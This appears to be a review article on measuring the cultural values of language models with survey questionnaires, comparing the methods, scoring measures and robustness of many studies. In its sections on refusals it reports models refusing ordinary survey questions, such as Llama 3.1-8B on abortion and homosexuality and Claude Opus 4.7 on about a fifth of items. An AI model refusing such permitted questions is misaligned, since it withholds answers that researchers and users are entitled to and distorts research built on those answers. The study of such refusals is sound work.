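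Surveys are worth keeping mainly because they record what large samples of real people answered, which no set of facts about a country can replace. Their wording also has a known history. When Nguyen and Ahmad asked about "the role of God" instead of using the survey's own phrase, the typical noise-to-signal ratio for that question was 1.45, compared with 0.95 for the original wording.

Researchers can use surveys without reducing culture to nationality. Wightman and colleagues used the European Social Survey of 2023–2024, which had 50,116 respondents in 29 European countries and Israel. For each person and question, they divided the distance between the person's answer and the model's most frequent answer by the number of points on the scale, then subtracted the result from 1. If a person answers 8 on a 10-point scale and the model's most frequent answer is 5, the score is 0.7. This method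 doesn't require claiming that the model has a culture, and researchers can use it to compare people by schooling or income as well as by country.

The models' answers were closer to those of people who were richer, better educated or from more western countries. Country alone explained about as much of the variation in agreement as all 15 social characteristics together, and the two combined explained considerably more. A weakness of the score is that a model giving cautious answers can score fairly well against everyone without reflecting anyone's priorities, because answers near the middle of the range of opinion are never very far from anyone's.

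## Giving models the survey questions that people answered

Most studies of values in language models reuse a survey that people have already answered. A researcher gives the questions to a model and checks which country's answers the model's come closest to. She has to make a choice at each step, and any of these choices can change the result:

1. She chooses the questions. They may be the ten behind the Inglehart–Welzel map, the 24 in the VSM, or a large part of the WVS.
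2. She adapts the wording. For example, Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, replaced "your life" with "human life" and dropped questions about income and health, because models tend to refuse personal questions.
3. She collects answers. She decides whether the prompt names a country, how often to repeat each question, and how much randomness to allow. The setting for randomness is the *temperature*. At zero, the model almost always picks the most probable next word.
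4. She turns the replies into scores by extracting a number from each, deciding what to do about refusals, and applying the survey's formula if it has one.
5. She compares the scores with the human data, using some measure of similarity.

### From missing words to the cultural map

This design is older than ChatGPT. Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein (2022), in *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values*, tested mBERT, XLM and XLM-R, three multilingual models that had learned to predict hidden words and couldn't hold a conversation. They therefore turned survey questions into sentences with a gap, such as "Having sufficient time for personal or home life is ___", and looked at how probable the model found each of two opposite words:

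score = log P(important) − log P(unimportant)

If the model gives "important" a probability of 0.20 and "unimportant" 0.02, the score is the natural logarithm of 10, or about 2.3. If the probabilities are reversed, the score is about −2.3.

They did this for the 24 VSM questions and 238 from the WVS, in 13 languages that are each spoken mainly in one country, such as Greek and Korean. Then they checked whether the models ranked the 13 countries in the same order as the surveys. The rank correlations ran from −0.44 to 0.38 on Hofstede's dimensions and from −0.38 to 0.50 on the WVS topics, and none was statistically significant. With only 13 countries, a correlation has to reach about 0.55 to be significant, so this was a weak test. But the models' rankings also agreed poorly with one another. Although mBERT and XLM were both trained on Wikipedia, their rankings on masculinity correlated at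 −0.41.

A flaw in the method might explain some of this. The score depends on the two words as well as on the sentence around them. If the word for "unimportant" is rare in some language, every question with that pair of words will tend to score high in that language, whatever its speakers value.

Later models could answer the questions directly. Tao, Viberg and colleagues gave the ten map questions to five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023; expanded version in *PNAS Nexus*, September 2024). The prompt began "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question". They averaged each model's answers over ten wordings of the prompt, except for GPT-3, which received only one. They then computed each model's coordinates as the survey researchers do for countries and measured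 the straight-line distance to each of 107 countries and territories.

All five models leaned towards self-expression and were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. In 2026, all ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place also leaned towards self-expression, though their exact positions were much less stable.

A model 0.20 units from Finland may still answer the questions differently from Finns, because the map reduces ten answers to two numbers and differences can cancel out. For example, a model could land exactly on Finland if it rated God as less important than Finns do but favored respect for authority more than they do.

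Tao and colleagues also tested *cultural prompting*. They told the model that it was an average person born and living in a particular country or territory, then measured the distances again. This method costs almost nothing, works in any language, and requires no further training. GPT-4o's average distance from the country named in the prompt fell from 2.42 to 1.57, and the distance shrank for 71 percent of countries. It fell from 4.10 to 0.36 for Jordan but rose from 0.20 to 2.43 for Finland.

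Since GPT-4o started so close to Finland, it must have moved at least 2.23 units when told to be Finnish. Its answers evidently reflect some of what distinguishes Finns from the average person, but exaggerate it. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Software that searched for better prompts improved the average result further but still failed for some countries.

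### Hofstede's questionnaire and the arbitrary constant

Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, gave the VSM to ten models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5, Llama 3 and three sizes of Qwen 2.5. Each model answered as "an average person" from each of 20 countries, in each of 20 languages. The models gave all the countries similar profiles, with scores near the middle of nearly every dimension. The VSM's constants can't explain the similarity, because they shift every country's score equally.

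The clustering makes the plain distance from a country's published scores misleading. India came out as the best match, but only because its published scores are close to the average of all 20 countries. Sukiennik and colleagues therefore divided one distance by another:

deviation ratio = (country's average distance from the global average) / (model's average distance from the country)

If a country's published scores lie 20 points from the global average, a model that misses them by 10 points gets a ratio of 2, and one that misses by 25 gets 0.8. A model that gave the global average for every country would miss by 20 and get a ratio of 1.

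The results are poor against that benchmark. The ratio was 1.99 for the United States and 1.13 for Germany, and barely above 1 for Japan, India and Spain. It was below 1 for the other 15 countries, with a low of 0.59 for Bangladesh, so the models would have done better on those countries by giving the global average every time. However, the choice of constants may account for some of the error.

Sukiennik and colleagues found no sign that models favour the country they come from. The Chinese models also matched the United States better than they matched China. They report that a country's ratio rises strongly with its economic output and with the share of web content in its main language. But the United States is far ahead of the other countries on all three measures, so it alone may account for much of the correlation.

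In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (December 2025), Luther and Brown gave the VSM to DeepSeek-V3 and V3.1, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. They ran the questionnaire 20 times in each of six conditions. The prompts were in English or Chinese, and either named no country or told the model to represent the United States or China. They set the temperature to 2, which is very high, to imitate the variety of a population. They also changed "Do you feel" to "Does the average person feel" so that the models would answer. GPT-5's scores therefore describe its estimate of how the average person feels, even when the prompt names no country.

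With English prompts that named no country, DeepSeek-V3 was 68.5 points from the United States, summed over the six dimensions, and GPT-5 was 76.75 points away. The study counts a total distance of up to 90 points as strong alignment, and four of the six models met that standard. GPT-4 was the furthest from the United States, at 191.75 points, and was closer to China, at 127.75.

Luther and Brown set the VSM's constants from their own results, choosing for each dimension the constant that put the midpoint of all the calculated scores at 50. The invented example below shows the effect on one model, whose power distance score is −15 before the constant is added. Countries X and Y have published scores of 40 and 80.

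| Scores in the study before the constant | Midpoint | Constant | The model's score | Distance from X | Distance from Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −60 to 20 | −20 | 70 | 55 | 15 | 25 |
| −60 to 0, without the highest-scoring model | −30 | 80 | 65 | 25 | 15 |

Removing another model from the study changed this model's match from X to Y, although its answers stayed the same. A single model's VSM score therefore has no meaning on its own. Shifting all six constants by 10 points could change a total by up to 60, enough to move GPT-5 from 76.75 to well outside the range for strong alignment.

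The constants do not affect how far a model's scores move when the prompt changes. The scores did move when the models were told in English to represent China, and their combined distance from China fell by 30 percent, though that percentage would change with different constants.

### Matching the average but not the spread

Researchers also disagree about how to compare answers. Libovický lists 25 earlier studies that gave models standardised surveys. Sixteen compared the answers with human data, and they used eight kinds of measure between them. The choice matters most when a country is divided. Suppose that people in an invented country rate from 1 to 5 how far abortion is justifiable, and a researcher asks three models the same question many times:

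| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 40% | 0% | 15% | 10% | 35% | 3.0 |
| Model A | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 3.0 |
| Model B | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.0 |
| Model C | 30% | 0% | 15% | 20% | 35% | 3.3 |

Which model is most like the country depends on the measure:

| | Gap between averages | Same most common answer | Wasserstein distance | KL divergence |
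|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | no | 1.6 | 1.90 |
| Model B | 2.0 | yes | 2.0 | 0.92 |
| Model C | 0.3 | no | 0.3 | 0.05 |

Model A always gives the same answer, which matches the average exactly, but only 15 percent of people chose that answer, and it represents neither of the two large groups. A study that compares averages, as Tao and colleagues' does, would rate Model A best. *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) reduces each country to its majority answers before comparing, and by that standard only Model B gets this question right.

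The other two measures take account of the spread. The *Wasserstein distance* is how many scale points people's answers would have to move, on average, to turn the country's distribution into the model's. *KL divergence* adds up q ln(q/p) over the possible answers, where q is the share of the model's responses that give an answer and p is the share of people who give it. Model C does best on both measures, but they differ on the other two models. KL divergence ignores the order of the options, so it doesn't count Model B's 1 as further than Model A's 3 from the 5 that many people chose.

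Correlation can also mislead because it ignores a constant gap between a model's answers and people's. *Multilingual != Multicultural* correlates the share of people in favour of each topic with the share of a model's responses in favour. If 20, 40 and 60 percent of people support three policies and the model's figures are 40, 60 and 80 percent, the correlation is 1, although the model is 20 points too favourable on each policy. Most pairs of countries in that study correlate at between 0.7 and 0.95, so a correlation of 0.8 with Japan would be weak evidence that a model resembles Japan in particular.

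### One model at several distances from the same people

To test how much the result depends on how answers are collected, Libovický gave 143 WVS questions to four small open models (7 to 9 billion parameters) and compared their answers with those of people in six countries. Some prompts asked only for a number, while others asked the model to reason step by step first. Libovický either took the single most probable reply (*greedy decoding*) or drew many replies at random.

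The main measure is the mean squared difference between the model's average answer and the country's across all questions, with answers scaled from 0 to 1. Between human populations, it ranged from 0.009 (the United States and Britain) to 0.069 (Germany and Iran). The table shows the results for a Mistral model that reasoned in English before answering.

| | US | UK | Germany | Czechia | Iran | China |
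|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.188 | 0.181 | 0.187 | 0.187 | 0.156 | 0.152 |
| Random draws | 0.022 | 0.025 | 0.035 | 0.030 | 0.050 | 0.048 |

The model is about as close to Americans as Czechs or Germans are with random draws, but much further from Americans than Germans are from Iranians with greedy decoding. The order of the countries also changes, with China the closest match under one setting and the United States under the other. A researcher's conclusion could therefore depend on which setting they used.

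Random draws brought the model closer to all six countries, which suggests that averaging explains some of the improvement. Suppose a model answers 5 in 60% of draws and 2 in the other 40%. Its greedy answer is 5, but its average over many draws is 3.8, which is closer to the middle of the scale and therefore closer to most countries' averages.

Libovický concludes that studies using greedy decoding and bare numbers may have underestimated how similar models are to people. This assumes that a true similarity exists. The better argument for reasoning and random draws, which Libovický also makes, is that they resemble ordinary chatbot use. Reasoning also does not always bring a model's answers closer to people's. Asking the Mistral model to reason first lowered its distance from Americans from 0.041 to 0.022 with random draws, but doubled it from 0.094 to 0.188 with greedy decoding.

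The averages stabilized after about 100 draws and KL divergence after several hundred, but most earlier studies used between one and ten.

### Opinions that go together

A model can match people's average answer to each question but differ in how the answers correlate. For example, people who want religion to play a larger role in society are also more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. A model could match the national average on both questions even if its answers to them were uncorrelated, or much more strongly correlated than people's.

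To check this, Libovický gave a model the whole questionnaire in each conversation, treated each conversation as one respondent, and correlated every pair of questions across conversations. The *self-correlation distance* summarises how much two groups' tables of correlations differ. The distance from Americans ranged from 0.78 to 0.95 for the other five populations and from 1.17 to 2.13 for the models in English.

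The Mistral setting with the best average agreement (0.022) had a self-correlation distance of 1.62. Its answers to different questions were more strongly correlated than people's, as if each conversation came from someone with unrealistically consistent opinions. Comparing each question separately would therefore have overestimated the model's similarity to Americans. Part of the effect may come from the set-up, because a model that has its earlier answers in context may stay consistent with them.

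Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, studied agreement between respondents, using *cultural consensus theory*. Anthropologists developed the theory in the 1980s for questions to which the researcher has no answer key. Suppose an anthropologist asks villagers which plants cure a fever and doesn't know herself. If they share a body of knowledge, the people who know it best should agree with one another most, so she can work out both the shared answers and who knows them:

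1. She correlates every pair of respondents across all the questions on a topic.
2. She finds the main pattern in these correlations, as in principal components analysis. A respondent's weight in that pattern, rescaled to run from 0 to about 1, is their *cultural competence*.
3. She averages the answers, weighted by competence. If a respondent with competence 1 answers 4 and another with competence 0.5 answers 1, the consensus is (4 × 1 + 1 × 0.5) / 1.5 = 3.
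4. She calculates what share of the total variation the main pattern explains. A high share means a strong consensus. If every pair among N respondents correlates at r, the share is r + (1 − r)/N, which is close to r in a large sample.

Pothugunta and Lalor applied this to 12 WVS topics in ten countries. They told ten models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama and Qwen, to answer as someone from each country. With six prompts per model, they had 60 sets of answers per country. The table shows four of the topics and separates ethnically diverse countries, such as Peru and the United States, from more homogeneous ones, such as Japan and Greece. "Extra agreement" is the share explained among models minus the share explained among people.

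| Topic | Same consensus answer, diverse countries | Same consensus answer, homogeneous countries | Extra agreement, diverse countries | Extra agreement, homogeneous countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious values | 100% | 80% | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Corruption | 80% | 88% | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Science and technology | 36% | 48% | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Happiness and well-being | 44% | 36% | −0.03 | −0.31 |

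On religion and corruption, the models usually reached the same consensus as people but agreed with one another more than people did. Pothugunta and Lalor call this *consensus inflation*. On science, the models agreed among themselves on answers that mostly differed from the human consensus. On well-being in the homogeneous countries, they agreed much less than people did.

The study's design produces some of the extra agreement. Suppose each model gives the same answers to all six prompts, and different models correlate at 0.3, as people do. The 60 sets of answers then amount to ten respondents, and the formula gives 0.3 + 0.7/10 = 0.37, compared with about 0.30 for a large human sample. The models would score 0.07 higher even though different models agree no more than people do. Several of the smaller differences in the study are about that size, though the difference for corruption in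 diverse countries is far larger.

The well-being result is also weak evidence about values. Its questions ask how often the respondent's family has gone without food, medicine, shelter or a cash income, or felt unsafe from crime at home, so a model that gets them wrong has misjudged people's circumstances. The word "competence" is odd for values, because an atheist in a religious country disagrees with the majority without lacking knowledge, unlike a villager who names the wrong plant. Pothugunta and Lalor themselves warn that a high score means only closeness to the majority pattern.

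### How much country matters

All of these comparisons group people by country, which makes sense only if country is strongly related to how far people agree with a model. Wightman and colleagues tested this on their agreement scores from the European Social Survey, which covered the most recent models in any of these studies, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They measured how much of the variation between respondents they could predict from country, from social characteristics such as income, schooling and religion, or from both.

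Country alone explained between 7 percent (for Mistral Large) and 28 percent (for Claude Opus 4.6) of the variation in how far people agree with a model. Country and social characteristics together explained only 28 to 43 percent, so people of the same country, class and religion still differ a good deal in their agreement.

Wightman and colleagues reweighted the respondents so that every country had roughly the same social mix. Otherwise, a country with more graduates, for example, would score higher if graduates agree more with models. The reweighting hardly reduced the differences between countries. For Claude Opus 4.6, the standard deviation of the country averages fell from 0.0315 to 0.0294. The gap between Sweden, with the highest average agreement, and Bulgaria, with the lowest, was 0.09, or about one point on an 11-point scale. No single social characteristic produced a gap that large.

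The result depended on which questions Wightman and colleagues counted as being about values. The full set includes opinions on gay rights, the European Union and climate change. When they used only the 21 questions from Schwartz's PVQ, country explained much less for the GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models, both in absolute terms and compared with the social characteristics. They suggest the wider set may pick up a country's political climate and media. If so, some of what researchers report as a model's cultural values may be positions on current political disputes, and Schwartz would call those positions attitudes.

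### What a match with a country can support

This design is good for detecting a broad lean. Studies with different questions and measures have repeatedly found that models answer more like people in rich Western countries than like people elsewhere. For example, *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) used questions from WVS questionnaires in several languages and from several periods, and reports that models matched a few countries reasonably well and most countries poorly. Researchers can also use the design to compare two versions of a model, as long as they keep the questions, prompts, settings and measure the same.

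The design is much less useful for explaining why a model's answers match people's. Wightman and colleagues avoided the WVS partly because models have probably learned its questions and published results from the web. When GPT-4o is asked to answer as a Jordanian and matches the survey almost perfectly, it may be reproducing material about the Jordanian survey from its training data. That knowledge would be useful, but it would not show that the model could predict Jordanians' answers to new questions. Researchers could test this by writing new questions or by using surveys completed after the model's training ended.

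The design also can't show whether a model acts on its answers. Tao and colleagues point out that people's answers to the WVS are related to what they do, but that this can't be assumed of a language model. For example, GPT-4o may answer a question about authority as a Finn would and still advise a parent to insist on obedience.

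## What happens when the same question is asked in another form

It means little that a model's survey answers match one country's if changing the questionnaire's layout would make them match another's. Layout affects people's answers too, so researchers need to compare the resulting shift in a model's answers with the differences they want to detect.

### Reversing the scale

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested five leading models of the time: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. They used 180 opinion questions with four-point scales, all of which people in the same 15 countries had answered. They varied two details of the format that shouldn't affect the answers. The scale ran either from 1 for "very important" to 4 for "not at all important" or in the opposite direction, and the model had to reply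 with either the number alone or the full text of the option.

Khan and colleagues put all answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The standard deviation between countries was 0.114, and changing the layout often shifted answers by more than that.

A distance of 0.114 is very small for a single answer. Neighbouring options on a four-point scale are 0.333 apart, so a one-step change in one answer is almost three times the benchmark. The average shift over the 180 questions reaches 0.114 when about a third of the answers move one step in the same direction, which is still a lot for a change of layout.

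The benchmark also doesn't measure how far people's average answers would move if the options were reversed. According to *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), such effects are generally modest in human surveys. The same study reversed the scale for Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, and the model's average answers moved by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The direction of the scale does not always matter much. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models matched people's opinions much worse on two-point scales than on longer ones, but that reversing a scale mostly made no significant difference. But the study measured the overall match with people, which can stay the same if some answers move closer to people's and others move away.

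Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, tested seven kinds of prompt change on models from four open families (Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen), using WVS questions and two other sets of opinion items. Their consistency score is the share of a question's versions on which a model gives its most common answer, so three identical answers out of four would score 0.75. The average was 0.93 when they swapped in synonyms, 0.89 when they paraphrased the instruction, 0.74 when they changed spacing and other formatting, and 0.33 when they reordered the options.

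The last figure looks too low, because reordering the options also lowered the score to 0.49 on factual questions, where a model that knows the right answer should choose it wherever it appears. If the score compared the letters that models chose rather than the options themselves, a model that always chose the same option would count as inconsistent. The other figures don't depend on this, and they suggest that models answer more consistently when a question is reworded than when its layout changes.

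### Cover letters and groups of countries

Khan and colleagues also tried a task in which the model answers no question about values. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters for technology jobs in two contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist, to make 100 pairs for each of Hofstede's six dimensions. The five models then rated the letters under four variations:

- They compared the two letters directly or rated each one alone.
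- They gave reasons before the rating or gave none.
- They used a scale with four, five or six points.
- They took the role of a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach.

There were 24 tests, one for each variation on each of the six dimensions, and 14 of them showed a statistically significant difference. Ratings on power distance changed only with the length of the scale, while those on long-term orientation changed under every variation except the first.

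Some of these variations are less trivial than they look. The hiring manager in the prompt works for "an organization focused on improvement and progress", but the applicant and the coach do not. That detail alone could favour a letter with a long-term outlook.

The sizes of the reported effects are also hard to interpret. For variations with two conditions, the formula multiplies each condition's average rating by its share of all the ratings, then subtracts one result from the other. If both conditions average 0.6 but one supplies 75 percent of the ratings, the effect is 0.45 − 0.15 = 0.30 instead of zero. This probably explains why an effect of 0.298 in one test was not significant, while an effect of 0.076 in another was. In the survey test, where the two layouts should have equal shares, the formula halves the true difference.

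In another experiment, Khan and colleagues tested whether a model's match with a culture on some dimensions predicts its match on others. They divided 65 countries among the five models and had each model answer the VSM as a person from each of its countries. They then grouped countries with similar scores, first on all six dimensions and then on every smaller subset of them. They compared groupings using the *adjusted Rand index*, which is 1 when two groupings are identical and about 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance.

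With only one or two dimensions, the index was close to chance, and with nearly all of them it rose above 0.8. The published scores of real countries followed much the same pattern. Dimensions that measure different things shouldn't predict one another very well. The result is a good reason not to call a model "Japanese" just because it matches Japan on individualism, but it doesn't show that models are less coherent than nations.

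### One answer against a national average

In their last test with the 180 questions, Khan and colleagues told the models to answer as a typical person from each of the 15 countries. With a simple prompt, the average distance between models and countries was 6.14 times the average distance between two countries. It fell to 1.94 times with a prompt that software had optimised using examples of real survey answers. They concluded that people from one country are a better substitute for people from another than a model is.

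The comparison is not quite fair to the models. They answered at temperature 0, so averaging three runs still amounts to one answer per question, whereas a country's figure is an average over a whole sample of people. A rough calculation shows how much this matters:

1. Take 0.114 as the standard deviation of the country averages on a typical question. Two countries then typically differ by 0.114 × √2, or about 0.16.
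2. Assume that individual answers within a country have a standard deviation of 0.3, or a little under one point on a four-point scale.
3. A typical German is then about 0.30 from the German average, and 0.30 / 0.16 is about 1.9.

On these assumptions, a real German would score almost the same as the models did with the optimised prompt. Another country's average is a better guide to Germany than one model's answers, but may also be a better guide than one German's answers.

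Averaging cannot explain the ratio of 6.14. Random answers would score between 2 and 3 on the same assumptions, so the models would have had to do far worse than chance. That is hard to believe of GPT-4o, whose answers were only 0.36 map units from Jordan's when Tao and colleagues told it to be Jordanian. The ratio could be this high if the scale ran in opposite directions in the prompts and the survey data, and the examples in the optimised prompt would have helped the models correct the mismatch.

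Libovický's comparison of greedy decoding with random draws gives a more direct estimate of how much single answers inflate the distance. When Llama 3 answered with only a number, its mean squared difference from Americans was 0.098 with greedy decoding and 0.073 with random draws. Single answers therefore inflated the distance by about a third, but the distance with random draws was still slightly larger than that between Germany and Iran.

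### A ranking that a neutral option removed

Early in 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o valued Pakistani lives above Chinese lives, and Chinese lives above American lives. Their prompts made the model choose between two outcomes. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether it would rather save a person from one country or from another, for every pair of 11 countries and in both orders. When the model had to answer on a four-point scale with no neutral option, its answers also produced a ranking of countries. When they added a fifth option, "no preference", GPT-4o chose it every time, and all 11 countries scored exactly 0.50.

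This result is striking, but it doesn't show that the model had no preference behind its forced ranking. If it had none, presenting each pair in both orders should have left the countries roughly level. But "somewhat prefer" is the weakest answer the four-point scale allows, so a very slight preference looks the same as a moderate one. The neutral answer may not show what the model prefers either, since a model could have learned that neutrality is the proper response to questions about human lives.

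Models often give neutral answers when researchers allow them. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to choose between abstract values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and let them answer "no preference" or "it depends." Depending on the model, 48 to 100 percent of replies were neutral. A complete ranking of a model's values may therefore consist largely of choices the model would not have made if it could have answered neutrally.

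### Measuring the noise

Khan and colleagues compared the effect of the layout with the differences between countries. In their noise-to-signal ratio, Nguyen and Ahmad instead compared the noise in a model's answers with the differences between models:

NSR = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

The three terms are the standard deviations across repeated runs, across 30 versions of the prompt, and between the models' averages. On the question about the importance of God, the ratio for Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, is (1.62 + 1.52) / 1.90 = 1.65.

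Adding the two standard deviations exaggerates the noise. When two sources of variation are independent, their squares add up, so the combined noise for Gemma2-2B is √(1.62² + 1.52²) = 2.22, and the ratio is 1.17. Nguyen and Ahmad knew this and chose the sum as a cautious upper limit. The choice makes a difference to some pairs:

| Model and question | σ_seed | σ_prompt | σ_culture | Published ratio | Ratio with squares |
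|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, importance of God | 1.62 | 1.52 | 1.90 | 1.65 | 1.17 |
| GPT-4o, happiness | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 1.19 | 0.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, homosexuality | 0 | 1.23 | 2.16 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| AceGPT-7B, abortion | 4.12 | 3.97 | 1.46 | 5.56 | 3.92 |

With squares, about 37 of the 117 pairs are above 1 instead of 49, and GPT-4o has three such questions instead of six. A few pairs are so close to 1 that rounding could move them across it. Even by this more lenient count, the noise is larger than the differences between models for nearly a third of the pairs.

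The ratio applies when a researcher asks only once. Averaging over many prompts removes much of the noise. With 30 independent prompts, the error in Gemma2-2B's average would be about 2.22 / √30 = 0.41, or roughly a fifth of the spread between models. But averaging helps only with differences that cancel out. Mistral-7B's shift of 2.4 map units was between averages, each over ten wordings in one tone. Across all the models, the friendly and the combative tone both tended to push answers towards self-expression and secular values, so adding more prompts in those tones would not have cancelled this effect.

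The name σ_culture is misleading because the measure includes no data on human cultures. Nguyen and Ahmad used the study's 88 countries only to draw the map. On the homosexuality question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different rating from its first on 25 of the 29 other prompts, but its ratio is only 0.57 because the models disagree widely on that question. Its true ratios may be higher, since Nguyen and Ahmad could not vary its random seed and its σ_seed is therefore zero.

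GPT-4o mini shows that a low ratio does not prove validity. Its answers were very repeatable, with a median ratio of 0.00, as low as any model's in the study. But they placed it further from the average country than any other model. Its position on the axis from survival to self-expression was 6.05, compared with 3.66 for GPT-4o, which is from the same company and was given the same prompts.

### Refusals as missing data

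Two of the twelve models could not be placed on the map, because the calculation requires an answer to every question. Llama 3.1-8B refused the questions about homosexuality and abortion on all 30 prompts. AceGPT-7B, which its developers had trained further on Arabic text, refused the one about national pride. But when Nguyen and Ahmad increased the randomness, Llama 3.1-8B answered the question about homosexuality three times out of ten.

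Newer models also refuse to answer. Wightman and colleagues found that, on questions from the European Social Survey, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 20.8 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 4.6 percent and DeepSeek V4 1.2 percent.

Survey researchers worry less about missing answers when they are missing at random. These are not. Models tend to refuse the questions on which societies disagree most, and so the questions that do most to separate countries on the map. A researcher can handle the gaps in several ways, and each has a cost:

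- She can drop the questions. Wightman and colleagues compared their ten models on the questions that all of them had answered, which excluded eight, mostly on controversial topics or specific institutions. This lowered GPT-5.5's average agreement with Europeans from 0.607 to 0.581 but left Claude Opus 4.7's almost unchanged (0.746 and 0.745), so the gap between the two models grew.
- She can fill them in. As an illustration, Nguyen and Ahmad gave AceGPT-7B the middle of the scale for national pride. The model then landed near countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe, with no Arab country nearby, but nobody knows whether the middle is what it would have answered.
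- She can reword them. Nguyen and Ahmad had tried their noisier wording, "the role of God", partly because AceGPT-7B refused the survey's own. When they restored the original, the question about abortion became the noisiest of the ten instead.

None of these methods recovers the missing answer. A researcher can at least report how often each model refused each question, and check whether her conclusion holds when she fills in the missing answers in different ways.

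### Letting the model answer in its own words

The multiple-choice format itself may be at fault. In *Break the Checkbox*, Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025) told five models to answer as a married, well-educated 52-year-old man from Germany, Bangladesh or the United States. They asked each model the ten map questions in four formats. The first used the survey's options, and the second reversed them. In the third, the model had to take a clear stance on a statement such as "Abortion is always justifiable", and in the fourth it could respond to the statement freely. GPT-4o converted the free answers into points on the survey's scale, and its scores matched the researchers' own in about 96 percent of a sample.

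Their softer measure of agreement gives partial credit for near misses, much like Wightman and colleagues' score. The table shows the average over the five models (GPT-4o, GPT-4, Llama 3.3, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek-R1), all prompted in English.

| | Survey options | Reversed options | Clear stance | Free response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 69% | 71% | 60% | 72% |
| Bangladesh | 73% | 73% | 78% | 72% |
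| United States | 59% | 55% | 69% | 67% |
| All three | 67% | 66% | 69% | 70% |

Kabir and colleagues conclude that models match cultures better when researchers constrain them less. These averages only weakly support that conclusion. The best format was one of the two open ones in 10 of the 15 combinations of model and country, where chance alone would give seven or eight. The advantage comes almost entirely from the United States.

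The open formats also change the question itself. Agreeing that abortion is *always* justifiable is different from rating how justifiable it is from 1 to 10. For Hofstede's questionnaire, the open version asks for an opinion on whether something is of utmost importance "for the Germans", which tests what the model knows about Germans more than how it answers as one. The results on that questionnaire also favour the open formats, but some of them are correlations across only three countries. Two random rankings of three countries match perfectly one time in six, so a perfect correlation there is weak evidence.

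The evidence of instability is much stronger. Reversing the options hardly changed the overall average, but it lowered GPT-4o's agreement with Bangladesh from 85 to 62 percent and GPT-4's with the United States from 74 to 49 percent. It also raised Mistral Large 2's agreement with Bangladesh from 57 to 76 percent. GPT-4o therefore appears to represent Bangladeshis far better than Mistral does in the original format, but worse when the options are reversed.

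### What stays the same

In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) reached a more favourable conclusion. They asked GPT-4o and several open models, including Llama 2 and 3, some 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics. They checked whether the answers stayed the same across paraphrases, related questions on one topic, translations, and multiple-choice and open formats. The larger models were at least as consistent as the 165 people who took the paraphrase and related-question tests. These models were more consistent on uncontroversial topics than on controversial ones. Llama 3, like the human participants, was very consistent about women's rights and very inconsistent about euthanasia.

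The comparison with people favours the models, for much the same reason that Khan and colleagues' comparison disadvantages them. Moore and colleagues used the probabilities a model gave to each option, but only a single choice from each person. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 55 percent on one wording and 45 percent on another, its most likely answer changes but its inconsistency score is close to 0, while a person who switches from yes to no gets the maximum score, about 0.46. The average inconsistency on related questions was 0.19 for Llama 3 and 0.29 for people, and the difference in method could account for some of that gap.

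Still, the two sets of results conflict less than their titles suggest. Moore and colleagues mostly reworded questions, and Kamal and colleagues also found models fairly steady when only the wording changed. The large shifts in the other studies came mainly from changes to the options, the scale, the tone or the model's role. The effect of rewording also depends on the kind of test. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), the standard deviation across rewordings of the prompt was 9.3 percent of the average for models' scores on Schwartz's 40-item questionnaire, but only 2.5 percent for their decisions in short scenarios.

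Broad tendencies also change less than exact values when the task changes. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, choose between pairs of outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. The models' broad ranking of different kinds of outcome stayed much the same. But the rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another, such as lives in one region for lives in another, typically changed by a factor of about 2.5 from one task to the next. When the models compared countries on subjective traits such as beauty or "vibes", they favoured richer countries more with no task than on average across the tasks.

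The cultural map shows the same contrast. In Nguyen and Ahmad's replication, with neutral-tone prompts, the ten models with a position on the map scored from 0.88 to 6.05 on the survival–self-expression axis, all above the average country's score of about 0.4. On the traditional–secular axis, they scored from −1.72 to 3.96, on both sides of the average country. So the models all lean towards self-expression but have no common position on religion and authority.

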